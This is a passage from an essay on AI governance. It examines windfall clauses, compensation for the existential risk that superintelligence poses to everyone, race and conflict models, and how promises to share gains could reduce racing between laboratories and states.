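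A stake pays out at every level of profit, so these plans don't depend on a windfall being unlikely, and they cost the companies something immediately. At its October 2025 valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth $25 billion, nearly 40 times the expected cost that O'Keefe and colleagues calculated for their clause. Companies that offer this much presumably expect something in return. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. O'Keefe and colleagues had predicted the regulation motive, which can apply even when a promise is costly.

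Public stakes have their own problems. Windfall Trust warns that a government that owns part of an AI company has a reason to protect the company's profits, perhaps by regulating it lightly or keeping out new competitors. Investors may also leave if they think a government that has taken shares once will do it again. And a national fund helps only that country's citizens. If Sanders's $7 trillion fund paid out 4% a year, each American would get about $820, but the same money split among everyone in the world would come to $34 each. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a private contract to a tax partly because a contract can send money across borders, which legislators rarely do.

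The Windfall Trust started from the global version. O'Keefe and colleagues had sketched a trust of that name as one way to distribute the proceeds of their clause, with every living person an equal beneficiary. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes a later plan, in which the trust would hold assets for all humanity and pay a basic income to the poorest people first, gradually raising the minimum. Anna Yelizarova, one of the trust's founding researchers, argues for worldwide dividends in *The Missing Institution*. But a trust needs funders, and much of the group's recent work is advice for governments, such as the policies collected in Windfall Trust's *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*.

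Anthropic's proposal also makes promises that depend on future events, but the trigger is unemployment rather than a company's profits. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* summarizes it in three stages. Wage insurance and savings accounts invested in capital would start now. More generous unemployment benefits would follow if unemployment reached recession levels. Payments resembling a universal basic income, and new kinds of taxes, would come only if unemployment rose higher than ever before. People could therefore receive help even if competition had kept every company's profits far below 1% of gross world product. But they would depend on a government to collect the money, and people in countries without AI companies to tax might get nothing.

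## Fairness to people who bear the risk

Bostrom's fairness argument covers even people who have nothing to bargain with and whose governments have no AI companies to tax, because they could die if a project elsewhere goes wrong. In steps, the argument runs:

1. Building superintelligence puts everyone on Earth at some risk of death.
2. Many of these people never agreed to take the risk.
3. Anyone who endangers others without their agreement owes them a share of the benefits if the venture succeeds.
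4. So whoever builds superintelligence owes everyone on Earth a share of the gains.

Bostrom calls this "a minimal requirement of fairness". None of the steps depends on how large the gains would be, so the argument would apply equally to a company that endangered everybody for a modest profit. It does depend on the risk being real, so someone who puts the risk at one in a billion should conclude that the project owes people almost nothing. But in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

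Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She would bear her share of the risk, so fairness requires that she also receive "some commensurate portion of the benefits" if things turn out well. They extend this requirement to at least every human alive during the dangerous transition.

They also propose a Risk Compensation Principle that isn't limited to AI. It says policymakers should consider arranging compensation for people put at risk by someone else's activities, even if the harm never happens. This matters most when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, either because whoever was responsible couldn't afford it or because the victims would be dead, with an AI that killed everyone as the extreme case.

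Bostrom and colleagues warn that a careless version of the principle could deter useful experiments and inventions. Suppose a project's risk costs outsiders $100 billion, its discoveries bring them benefits worth $150 billion, and its owners make $20 billion. The total gain is $70 billion. But if the owners had to pay for the risk and got no credit for the discoveries, they would lose $80 billion and cancel the project. A fair scheme would therefore subtract the benefits outsiders receive from what the owners owe, as long as those benefits reach the people who bear the risk. The girl in Azerbaijan, for example, does not benefit from a cure that companies sell only in rich countries.

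### The price of a 1% risk

Economists put a price on danger by looking at how much extra workers earn in risky jobs, or by asking people what they would pay for safety. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) stresses that it describes how people trade money against small changes in risk, not a price at which anyone would agree to die.

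Suppose that the value for an average person is $1.3 million, about 90 times average world income. A 1% risk of death then costs each person $13,000. For eight billion people, that comes to $104 trillion, nearly 90% of a year's world output. The size of the population hardly matters to this comparison, because

debt in years of world output = risk × (value of a life / average annual income).

The $1.3 million is probably too low. Robinson and colleagues calculate that three American agencies valued a life at 156 to 166 times average income, and that the OECD's 2012 figure for its members was 98 times. More recently, the OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* put the global value at $2.7 million in 2022 dollars, which would raise the debt to $216 trillion. The ratio may be smaller in poor countries, where people need more of their income for essentials. But people could reasonably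 demand more for accepting a risk than their incomes would let them pay to avoid it.

By default, the OECD recommends adjusting the value to each country's income. At 100 times output per person, a 1% risk would then entitle an American to about $85,000 and the girl in Azerbaijan to a little over $7,000. This adjustment makes sense when a government is deciding how much of its citizens' own money to spend on their safety, but much less sense when a foreign company is endangering them for profit, because it would make poor people the cheapest to endanger. The OECD accepts that a single value may be appropriate for policies that affect several countries, such as climate policies, and a single value seems clearly appropriate for superintelligence.

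Nobody could pay $104 trillion at once. Spread over forty years, it would be $2.6 trillion a year before interest, or about 2% of today's world output. That is slightly more than a firm with profits of 10% of gross world product would owe under the 2020 windfall schedule. A 10% risk would cost more than ten times as much, because the price per percentage point would rise.

Without growth, even installments couldn't compensate the average person for the risk. If superintelligence only moved existing output into the winner's hands, the average person couldn't end up richer than today, however the winner divided it. People would have risked their lives for, at best, what they already had. The fairness argument would then be a reason not to build superintelligence. With planetary growth of 75 times today's output, the debt for a 1% risk would be about 1% of a single year's output. Paying it would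 require a great deal of growth but no resources from space.

Reducing the danger also reduces the debt. Cutting the risk from 1% to 0.5% would remove $52 trillion of it, and people would benefit whether or not the winner kept its promises. Jones makes a similar calculation for the United States, where policymakers value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. If the danger came within the next two decades, he thinks spending 5% of national output a year to reduce it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked.

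This calculation gives no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify governments spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The lives of people alive today are valuable enough to support both safety spending and a claim to compensation.

### How much risk wealth can make up for

The price of a small risk is a poor guide to a large one, because people's lives become more valuable to them as they get richer, while additional money becomes less valuable. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that a journal published the following year, studies how much danger people should accept in return for growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year that it runs. Society should keep running it as long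 as

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c) < g / δ.

Here u(c) is the value to a person of consuming c, with death counted as zero, and u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The left side, v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. The right side, the growth rate g divided by the annual risk δ, is 10 in this case. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption, so consumption can grow somewhat before v reaches 10.

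How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people. With logarithmic preferences, v rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times higher at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With a relative risk aversion of 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk has reached 4%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, the right side would be only 5, and society shouldn't run the AI at all under either set of preferences.

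Jones also considers a one-time risk when people switch the AI on. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case, including one in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. The two columns on the right assume that AI also halves death rates, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Relative risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer life | Infinite consumption and longer life |
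|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Even the cosmic endowment couldn't provide infinite consumption. Yet someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 should refuse an 8% risk of death to get it if they wouldn't also live longer, because their satisfaction has a ceiling and an average American is already fairly close to it.

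The same reasoning can be applied to an equal share of the gains at each of the scales used earlier. If c₀ is what a person consumes now and c is what they would consume after receiving the share, the highest one-off risk worth taking is

p = 1 − u(c₀) / u(c).

The next table uses Jones's value of six for v and compares the share with today's standard of living. It leaves out the ordinary growth people would enjoy without AI. Including that growth would lower the figures.

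| How people value consumption | Gains equal to today's output | Planetary growth (gains of 75) | Cosmic scale (gains of 10^34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 10% | 42% | 93% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2 | 7.7% | 14.1% | 14.3% |
| Relative risk aversion of 3 | 5.9% | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Satiable preferences therefore mean that the winner loses little by sharing, but also that everybody else gains less from their share, so the share can make up for less risk. With a relative risk aversion of 2, an equal share of planetary growth would be enough to make almost any ordinary frontrunner sign, but not to make up for a one-in-six chance of death, and adding all the reachable galaxies would barely help.

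Galaxies raise the acceptable risk much more for people with logarithmic preferences, from 42% to 93%. Bostrom's appeal to cosmic abundance would do more to persuade these people to accept a dangerous project than to persuade people whose wants run out. Jones finds it unappealing that, with logarithmic preferences, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

The formula also gives the compensation a project would have to pay for smaller risks. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 2 would need their consumption to rise permanently by about 6% to make up for a 1% risk, 46% for a 5% risk, and 200% for a 10% risk. For a 14% risk they would need 43 times what they consume now, and above 14.3% no amount would be enough. With planetary growth, compensating everybody for a 10% risk would take less than 3% of the gains, and for a 14% risk more than half. An equal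 split of the gains would be the right compensation only if the risk were close to the highest that money could make up for.

These figures are for an average person. Jones points out that people with less would be more willing to risk their lives for a higher standard of living, because extra consumption is worth more to them. The girl in Azerbaijan might therefore accept a risk that a rich Californian would refuse. But she would have no reason to accept it if the Californian were going to keep the proceeds.

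### Longer life as compensation

A longer life can make up for much larger risks than money can. Jones explains that medical progress and extinction risk both change a person's chance of staying alive, so the falling value of each extra dollar matters much less. The acceptable risks in his model therefore rise a lot when AI also halves death rates.

Bostrom considers a much greater improvement in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's. They would then live for about another 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everybody, it increases life expectancy when

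(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. Bostrom compares this choice to dangerous surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. Around 170,000 people already die every day, so doing nothing is not safe either.

The highest acceptable risk is still large if people gain less from a longer life. With the mild risk aversion of 0.26 that Bostrom uses, it falls only to about 93%. When people imagined a pill for eternal youth, the median age they wanted to reach was 120. A 30-year-old who wants to live that long would have 90 years left instead of 40, and could accept a risk of up to 56%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. None of these gains requires resources from space.

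In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI could kill him before he turns 65. On Bostrom's account, older people should generally prefer an earlier launch because they have less time to wait, but Bostrom allows that people may disagree about the risk or care about others who would benefit from waiting. He also says that his models don't support any specific policy by themselves. His rough advice is to develop the capability quickly and then be prepared to slow down before using it fully.

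Bostrom leaves out who would receive the benefits, which is the more important limitation for the fairness argument. His comparison with surgery works for a patient who gets the cure. Someone who can't get the new medicine keeps their remaining 40 years of life if the launch succeeds and loses them if it fails, so even a 1% risk of failure leaves them worse off.

Average life expectancy can hide this problem. Suppose only one person in ten received the treatment. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would still be 176 years, and Bostrom's formula would allow a 77% risk, even though nine-tenths of humanity would bear that risk without gaining any years of life. A developer who defends a dangerous launch by pointing to longer lives should therefore have to guarantee the treatment to everyone, and a cash payment of $13,000 would be a poor substitute.

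### Consent, death and the size of the share

Paying people for a risk doesn't mean that they agreed to it. Someone who drives across a stranger's garden and leaves money on the doorstep has still trespassed. People do impose some risks on each other without asking, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had a veto. But these risks are small, and most people both impose them and benefit from being allowed to. The girl in Azerbaijan imposes no comparable risk on the staff of an AI company.

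Bostrom can reply that he called sharing a minimal requirement, which leaves room for other requirements, such as giving people a say in the decision. A developer might argue that people would have agreed to the risk if asked. That is plausible if the risk is small and the compensation is good, but much less plausible if the risk is so high that many people would refuse any amount of money. A calculation for an average person also can't show that everyone would agree.

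The dead also cannot be paid. The Risk Compensation Principle deals with this by paying people for the danger they faced, whether or not it killed anyone. But if the money comes from the gains, only survivors of a successful launch can collect it. Each payment then has to be larger to be worth the same in advance, by about 1% for a 1% risk and by 25% for a 20% risk. Some people would still miss out, such as an old woman who survived the dangerous period but died of natural causes before payments began. A project could reduce this unfairness by paying part of the compensation early with its investors' money.

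Partial catastrophes are harder to deal with. Bostrom notes that x in his formula could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The formula would then favor a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity as long as the remaining 4% lived for 1,400 years. Jones's model similarly treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population. Compensation can be reasonable when everybody has the same chance of dying and of benefiting. But when a developer knows that some people will die so that others can live longer, no payment to the survivors makes up for those deaths.

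A developer might answer that it owes nobody anything because a competitor would impose the same risk anyway. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes scientists who reason this way about a device that will destroy the world, and who say, "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" He replies that it also matters who develops a technology, when and in what circumstances, so one developer's choices can change the risk even if somebody will eventually build it. The excuse would also be open to every developer, so none would owe anything, although together they create all of the danger. A fairer rule would charge each developer for its contribution to the risk, including those that lose the race, though the losers would have no windfall to pay with.

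Even if all these replies succeed, the argument supports a share in proportion to the risk, which can be much less than an equal share of the gains. Everyone faces roughly the same chance of dying in an extinction, which is a reason to pay everyone roughly the same amount. A ten-year-old has more years to lose than a ninety-year-old, but the OECD advises against adjusting the value of a life for age because the evidence is too weak. Paying everyone $13,000 for a 1% risk could leave the winner with nearly all of a very large windfall. The larger the gains, the smaller the fraction needed to compensate everyone, so cosmic abundance weakens this argument for giving most of the gains away.

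Bostrom's phrase about giving everybody a share of "the upside" might suggest a more generous principle that treats the people at risk as investors. If a trustee secretly bets a client's savings and wins, courts can make the trustee hand over the winnings as well as the original money. By analogy, a company that gambled with everyone's lives should give everyone part of its winnings. But the trustee's winnings came from the client's money, whereas the danger to other people is a side effect of building superintelligence, and a company that could remove that danger at no cost would earn just as much.

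## Whether promised sharing reduces racing and conflict

Bostrom argues that a promise to share the gains from superintelligence could reduce its danger as well as compensate people for it. If everyone gains equally whichever project succeeds, people have less reason to fight over who builds superintelligence first. A project that can prove it will share should also attract more supporters and make fewer enemies.

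Bostrom says that a race dynamic exists when one project fears being overtaken by another, real or imagined. He thinks the Allies would probably have built the atomic bomb more slowly if they hadn't wrongly believed that Germany might be close to one. Projects in a race spend less on safety and are less willing to share ideas about it. If the rivals are powerful states, the one that is losing might attack the other's project in desperation, and the leader might strike first because it expects this. Bostrom expects most of the harm from a race to come from neglected precautions.

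A promise to share mainly reassures the rivals of the party that makes it. If an American laboratory promises to share with China, a Chinese laboratory has less to fear from losing the race, but the Americans have as much to fear as before until they get a promise in return.

### Cutting safety to win

Box 13 of *Superintelligence* sketches a model of such a race, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) works it out in full. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

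A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival builds a working AI, the other teams get 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins. A promise to share lowers e.

Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team wins with probability 1/n anyway, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The two effects balance when

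s = µ / (e × n), which makes the risk of disaster 1 − µ / (e × n).

If µ is at least e × n, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams and µ = 0.5, the risk is 75% at e = 1, 50% at e = 0.5, and zero at e = 0.25. At e = 1, each team has only a one-in-eight chance of getting a working AI, compared with one in two if both had chosen complete safety.

The worst case is µ = 0, when the teams are equally capable and the one with the fewest precautions wins. Each then undercuts the others until nobody spends anything on safety. A partial promise doesn't help in this case, because any enmity (e) above zero still gives teams a reason to undercut each other. More teams also make the risk harder to remove. With five teams and µ = 0.5, e has to fall to 0.1 before the risk disappears.

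Real laboratories know something about their own capability and each other's. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for these cases, in which lowering enmity reduces the risk of disaster less. The table shows that risk for two teams with µ = 0.5.

| Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
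| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak can hope to win only by taking risks, and if both teams are weak, a risk-taking team wins. The example in which sharing removes all the danger therefore depends on the teams knowing unusually little about their own strength.

Armstrong and colleagues put every payoff on a scale from 0 to 1, so the absolute size of the prize matters only if it changes e. Suppose two equal blocs have logarithmic preferences and Jones's value of six for being alive. If the loser keeps only what it has now, e is 0.15 at present scale, 0.46 with planetary growth and 0.93 at the cosmic scale. Compared with winning a big enough prize, staying as you are seems almost as bad as dying. If the loser is sure of a quarter of the gains, e falls to 0.07, 0.10 and 0.01.

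For these blocs, then, a bigger prize makes an unshared race more dangerous, but a guaranteed quarter of the prize removes most of that danger, even without cosmic resources. The same guarantee would help less with blocs that have linear preferences, leaving e at 0.63 with planetary growth and 0.67 at the cosmic scale. If losing meant conquest, e would be higher at every scale, and money alone might not lower it much.

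### Brundage's objections

*Superintelligence 28*, an online reading group's guide to this part of the book, includes several objections from the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He doubts that safety and speed trade off as neatly as the model assumes. Many researchers care about safety, customers may prefer ethical companies, and a system that works closely with people may have to be safe to be useful, so companies might invest a lot in safety out of self-interest. Brundage concludes that the model is probably too simple to fit reality well and is mainly useful for testing assumptions and inspiring better models.

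He also notes that many of Bostrom's proposals assume that AI will improve quickly once it gets close to human level. A secretive international project makes less sense if progress is slow and difficult. The need for collaboration may also depend on which kind of AI people are building, since the term covers many kinds of research.

I think the first objection is right about only some precautions. A company has good commercial reasons to stop its product from deleting customers' files, but much weaker ones to spend six months testing a finished system for a danger no customer has noticed while a rival releases its own. A promise to share is meant to encourage the second kind of precaution, so Brundage's point makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it.

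### What rivals will pay to win

Races also waste resources. In a standard economic model of a contest, two rivals spend x and y on winning, and the first wins with probability x / (x + y). If both are risk-neutral and D is the difference between what the winner and the loser get, each keeps spending until

D × y / (x + y)² = 1,

which gives x = y = D/4. With a prize of 100 that goes entirely to the winner, each spends 25, so together they use up half of it. If the winner gets 75 and the loser 25, D is 50 and each spends 12.5. With an equal split they spend nothing.

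Only the difference between the winner's and loser's payoffs, D, matters, so a windfall clause that binds both rivals can make them compete less hard even if the money goes to outsiders. If the winner had to give half the prize to the rest of humanity, D would also be 50. But a dollar paid to the loser reduces D by two dollars, because the winner has one less and the loser one more. The 2020 schedule, which takes about a tenth of a firm's profits when they equal 2% of gross world product, would cut spending on the contest by only about a tenth.

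If preferences are linear, the rivals' spending rises in proportion to the prize until they run out of money. The next table uses the same three scales as before to show what happens when two equal blocs, each with half of the world's income, spend part of one year's income to win one year of the gains.

| How the blocs value resources, and the split | Present scale | Planetary growth | Cosmic scale |
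|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, winner takes all | 50% | Everything | Everything |
| Linear, 75–25 | 25% | Everything | Everything |
| Logarithmic, winner takes all | 22% | 56% | 95% |
| Logarithmic, 75–25 | 11% | 21% | 22% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2, winner takes all | 13% | 17% | 17% |
| Relative risk aversion of 2, 75–25 | 6% | 0.4% | Almost nothing |

Abundance can therefore make conflict worse or better. Blocs with linear preferences would spend all they had to win planetary growth. A 75–25 split wouldn't restrain them, because the winner would still get half of an enormous prize more than the loser; only an almost equal split would. In the last row, the loser's quarter is so satisfying that winning the larger share is hardly worth any effort. Planetary growth is enough to produce this effect too.

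### Newer models of the AI race

The most detailed recent model is in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers the period from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps a business of some value and one also wins a prize. The earlier a laboratory finishes, the better its odds of winning.

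A laboratory in this model accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly finishing early improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize as a share of the industry's total value. In Gan's main example, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month. These percentages measure cumulative danger over the whole period, not the probability of catastrophe. Under a rule that bound all three laboratories and was designed to maximize their joint profit, they would accept the delay for 0.25%. The formula depends on the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner alone, not on the industry's absolute value.

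Gan varies that part while holding κ fixed. The table converts π into the share of total value that each laboratory ends up with.

| Winner's share | Each loser's share | Computing power spent on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 83% | 8% | 95% | 81% |
| 67% | 17% | 50% | 75% |
| 50% | 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 33% | 33% | 0.3% | 12% |

An equal split achieves most of the reduction in risk that a common rule would, but it doesn't reach the common rule's 6% because each laboratory still ignores the danger its speed creates for the other two. Gan chose the 75% starting risk and several other inputs for illustration, so the direction of the results is more informative than the percentages. If the starting risk is 25%, removing the contest lowers it to about 10%.

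One laboratory achieves much less by slowing to the common rule's pace on its own. The other two reduce their research only from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits, but each laboratory would still gain as much from finishing early, so Gan expects the race to continue at the same speed.

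Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two states that are close to deploying AGI, and explicitly considers a windfall clause. A disaster would hurt both states equally, whichever of them caused it. So when a state compares deploying first with letting its rival do so, the cost of disaster is the same on both sides and cancels out. It deploys once the AGI is worth more than

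I / [(1 − 2S) × q],

where I is the cost of deploying, q the chance that the AGI is safe, and S the share of its value that goes to the state that comes second.

Suppose that deployment costs 1, the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, and each state would lose 100 in a disaster. If the loser of the race gets nothing, a state will deploy an AGI worth just over 1.1, although its own expected loss from disaster is 10. Deployment benefits the two states together only if the AGI is worth more than about 23. The loser would need a 48% share for these two thresholds to match. If each state would lose only 10 in a disaster, a 33% share would be enough.

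Tan's result therefore supports sharing almost equally when the possible disaster is very bad. It relies on the assumption that a state gains no safety by holding back, because its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AGI at once. That may be realistic at the very end of a race but is less so earlier. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled the choice before a race begins and found that two states can sustain cooperation if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. An exactly equal split also encourages free-riding, because each state would rather let the other pay for deployment. Bostrom suggests in an endnote that extra rewards for contributors could discourage this.

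Tan gives a reason to doubt that generous projects reduce racing. If a state thinks its AGI would be safer than its rival's, it has an extra motive to go first, equal to the harm from a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. In the example above, a state that believed its AGI was 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80% would deploy even if the AGI were worthless. A laboratory that thinks only it will share with humanity could reason the same way. Its generosity might also attract supporters, as OpenAI's mission did, and the extra talent and money would make it a faster competitor.

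These results come from equations, and experiments with real players are rarer. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares people with language models in a game in which two companies race for a prize. In each round, a company can play safe and advance one step, or take a risk and advance one and a half. Each risky choice raises the chance that the company will lose everything at the end. The language models adopted more extreme strategies than the people, whose choices varied more. But the experimenters varied the level of risk and not the loser's share, so the game doesn't test Bostrom's claim. In the game, a setback hurts only the company that took the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

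### Oil money and civil wars

Civil wars over oil and gas provide some evidence, though the prizes are far smaller than planetary growth. In *Commodity Price Shocks and Civil Conflict* (2013), the economists Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas compared Colombian municipalities as world prices changed. When oil prices rose, violence increased in oil-producing areas because armed groups had more to seize. Violence also increased in coffee-growing areas when coffee prices fell, because lower wages made fighting relatively more attractive. Extra wealth therefore increased conflict when one side could capture it and reduced conflict when it reached ordinary workers.

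The war in the Indonesian province of Aceh shows that the effect of a promise to share wealth depends heavily on whether people believe it. Separatists had been fighting there since 1976, and one of their complaints was that the central government took most of the income from the province's gas. In 2001 Indonesia passed a law that let Aceh keep 70% of its oil and gas revenue, but the war went on, and the government declared martial law two years later. A peace agreement in 2005 offered the same 70%, and this time the fighting stopped. The second agreement also let former rebels form local political parties, and foreign monitors watched the rebels disarm and government troops withdraw. The tsunami of December 2004 had changed both sides' priorities too, so the money doesn't fully explain the peace, but the failure of the 2001 offer shows that a large share isn't enough by itself.

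Sudan's 2005 peace agreement gave the government of the south half of the revenue from southern oil. The agreement helped to end a war that had lasted more than twenty years, but the revenue sharing ended when the south became independent in 2011. Within a year, the two countries were fighting along their border, partly over the fees for moving southern oil through northern pipelines.

Neither case resembles a race to invent something. In both, either side could go back to war if the other cheated, which a state that has lost the race to superintelligence might be unable to do.

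### A promise that the winner can break

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), argued that one reason rational states sometimes fight anyway is that they hide or exaggerate their strength when bargaining. Another is that they can't trust each other to keep an agreement, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than have a shootout. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff to stop them, so neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot.

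The same problem arises when one state is about to become much stronger. Its rival attacks early because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems Fearon describes. A decisive strategic advantage would be the largest such shift in history.

A simplified version of Fearon's model illustrates the value of a believable promise. Suppose a state discounts the future so that owning everything forever is worth 20 times as much as owning everything for one year. It has an even chance of winning a war this year but none next year, when its rival will have superintelligence. If it fights now, it can expect 10 years' worth, minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the most its rival can credibly offer is everything this year, which is worth 1. It should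 therefore attack unless its losses from the war would exceed 9 years' worth.

Now suppose the rival promises it a quarter of everything from next year on. If it is sure the rival will keep the promise, waiting is worth 5.75, and it should attack only if it would lose less than 4.25 from the war. If it thinks the rival has a one-in-five chance of keeping the promise, waiting is worth 1.95 and the promise makes little difference.

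The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Other countries can usually punish a treaty-breaking state by cutting trade or military cooperation, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from them. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which builds superintelligence alone will gain such an advantage, and concludes that its rivals could have a rational, self-interested case for attacking first. Those rivals would find a share of the resulting wealth far more attractive than risking nuclear war, if they could count on receiving it.

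Only a winner who can always use more is more tempted to break the promise when the prize is bigger. But rivals can't easily tell whether they face such a winner, because that winner has good reason to pretend to be easily satisfied.

### Sharing control before anyone wins

Fearon's remedy is for the rising state to give away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers used to do something like this when one of them gained territory and let the others make compensating gains. For superintelligence, this suggests sharing control of the AI as well as the income from it, before anyone has won the race.

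Cross-ownership, which Bostrom recommends, is the simplest form of sharing among companies. If two laboratories each own 25% of the other, their shareholders face the same stakes as in the 75–25 contest, and each laboratory would spend half as much on winning. The loser already has its shares, so it doesn't have to trust the winner to hand them over later. But the shares have value only while courts can enforce them, and a chief executive who wants to be first may not care what shareholders prefer. Competition authorities might also object, since rivals that own parts of each other have less reason to compete on price.

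States would need something closer to joint control. Bostrom imagines a group of countries that run one project together without authorizing it to take over the world, or several projects that advance in step so that none gains a decisive advantage. In 2014 he thought the necessary security might be almost unattainable. The scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single channel. Joint control also fails if one partner can copy the AI and run it alone, so the partners would have to guard it against each other as well as outsiders.

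The essay on war suggests building the commitment into the AI by training it to refuse to help its own country disempower others. The winner then couldn't use its advantage to break the promise. But the other countries would have to verify that the training had worked and that the owner couldn't undo it. The essay also mentions better lie detection, which could show whether leaders meant to honor a treaty when they signed it, but not whether they would still want to after winning.

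Tan proposes that states or companies deposit money with an independent custodian before they deploy an AGI, and forfeit the money if they deploy without a safety certificate. A similar deposit could back a promise to share. But it would have to be held where the winner couldn't seize it, and the parties couldn't deposit the prize itself because it wouldn't exist yet.

Laboratories could also share their research. Gan finds that if every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about capability, all three would slow to the pace of the common rule. None could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger created by its own work. In practice, publication takes time, companies would keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

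Most of these arrangements require the parties to monitor one another, which can make a race worse. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know more. Tan finds that reliable monitoring calms both states while AGI is far off, but could cause a sprint near the end, when the trailing state learns it is about to lose. He therefore recommends introducing monitoring together with a guaranteed share, so that the trailing state has less reason to deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

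## Legitimacy, common ownership and the deep-seabed precedent

A guaranteed share might persuade a trailing state to slow down, but most people live in neither of the leading states and would still have no influence over what either builds. Bostrom comes close to this problem in *Superintelligence* when he says, without argument, that collaboration would improve the "moral legitimacy" of the eventual allocation of resources (p. 253) and that the potential of superintelligence "belongs to all of humanity" (p. 254).

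Two arguments could support Bostrom. One is that people who hold power over everyone owe everyone a justification, which usually leads to giving people a say in the decisions. The other is that superintelligence draws on resources that nobody in particular owns, and common ownership of them would entitle people to part of the proceeds.

### Power over everyone

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military power, stop anyone else from building superintelligence and take control of resources in space. Forethought calls this speculative. But even if space were out of reach, the project could still disarm everyone else on Earth, so the need to justify its power doesn't depend on resources in space or even on economic growth.

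Democratic theorists often start from the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, explains that a good outcome isn't enough because people need a say to govern their lives together with others instead of being exposed to forces they can barely control.

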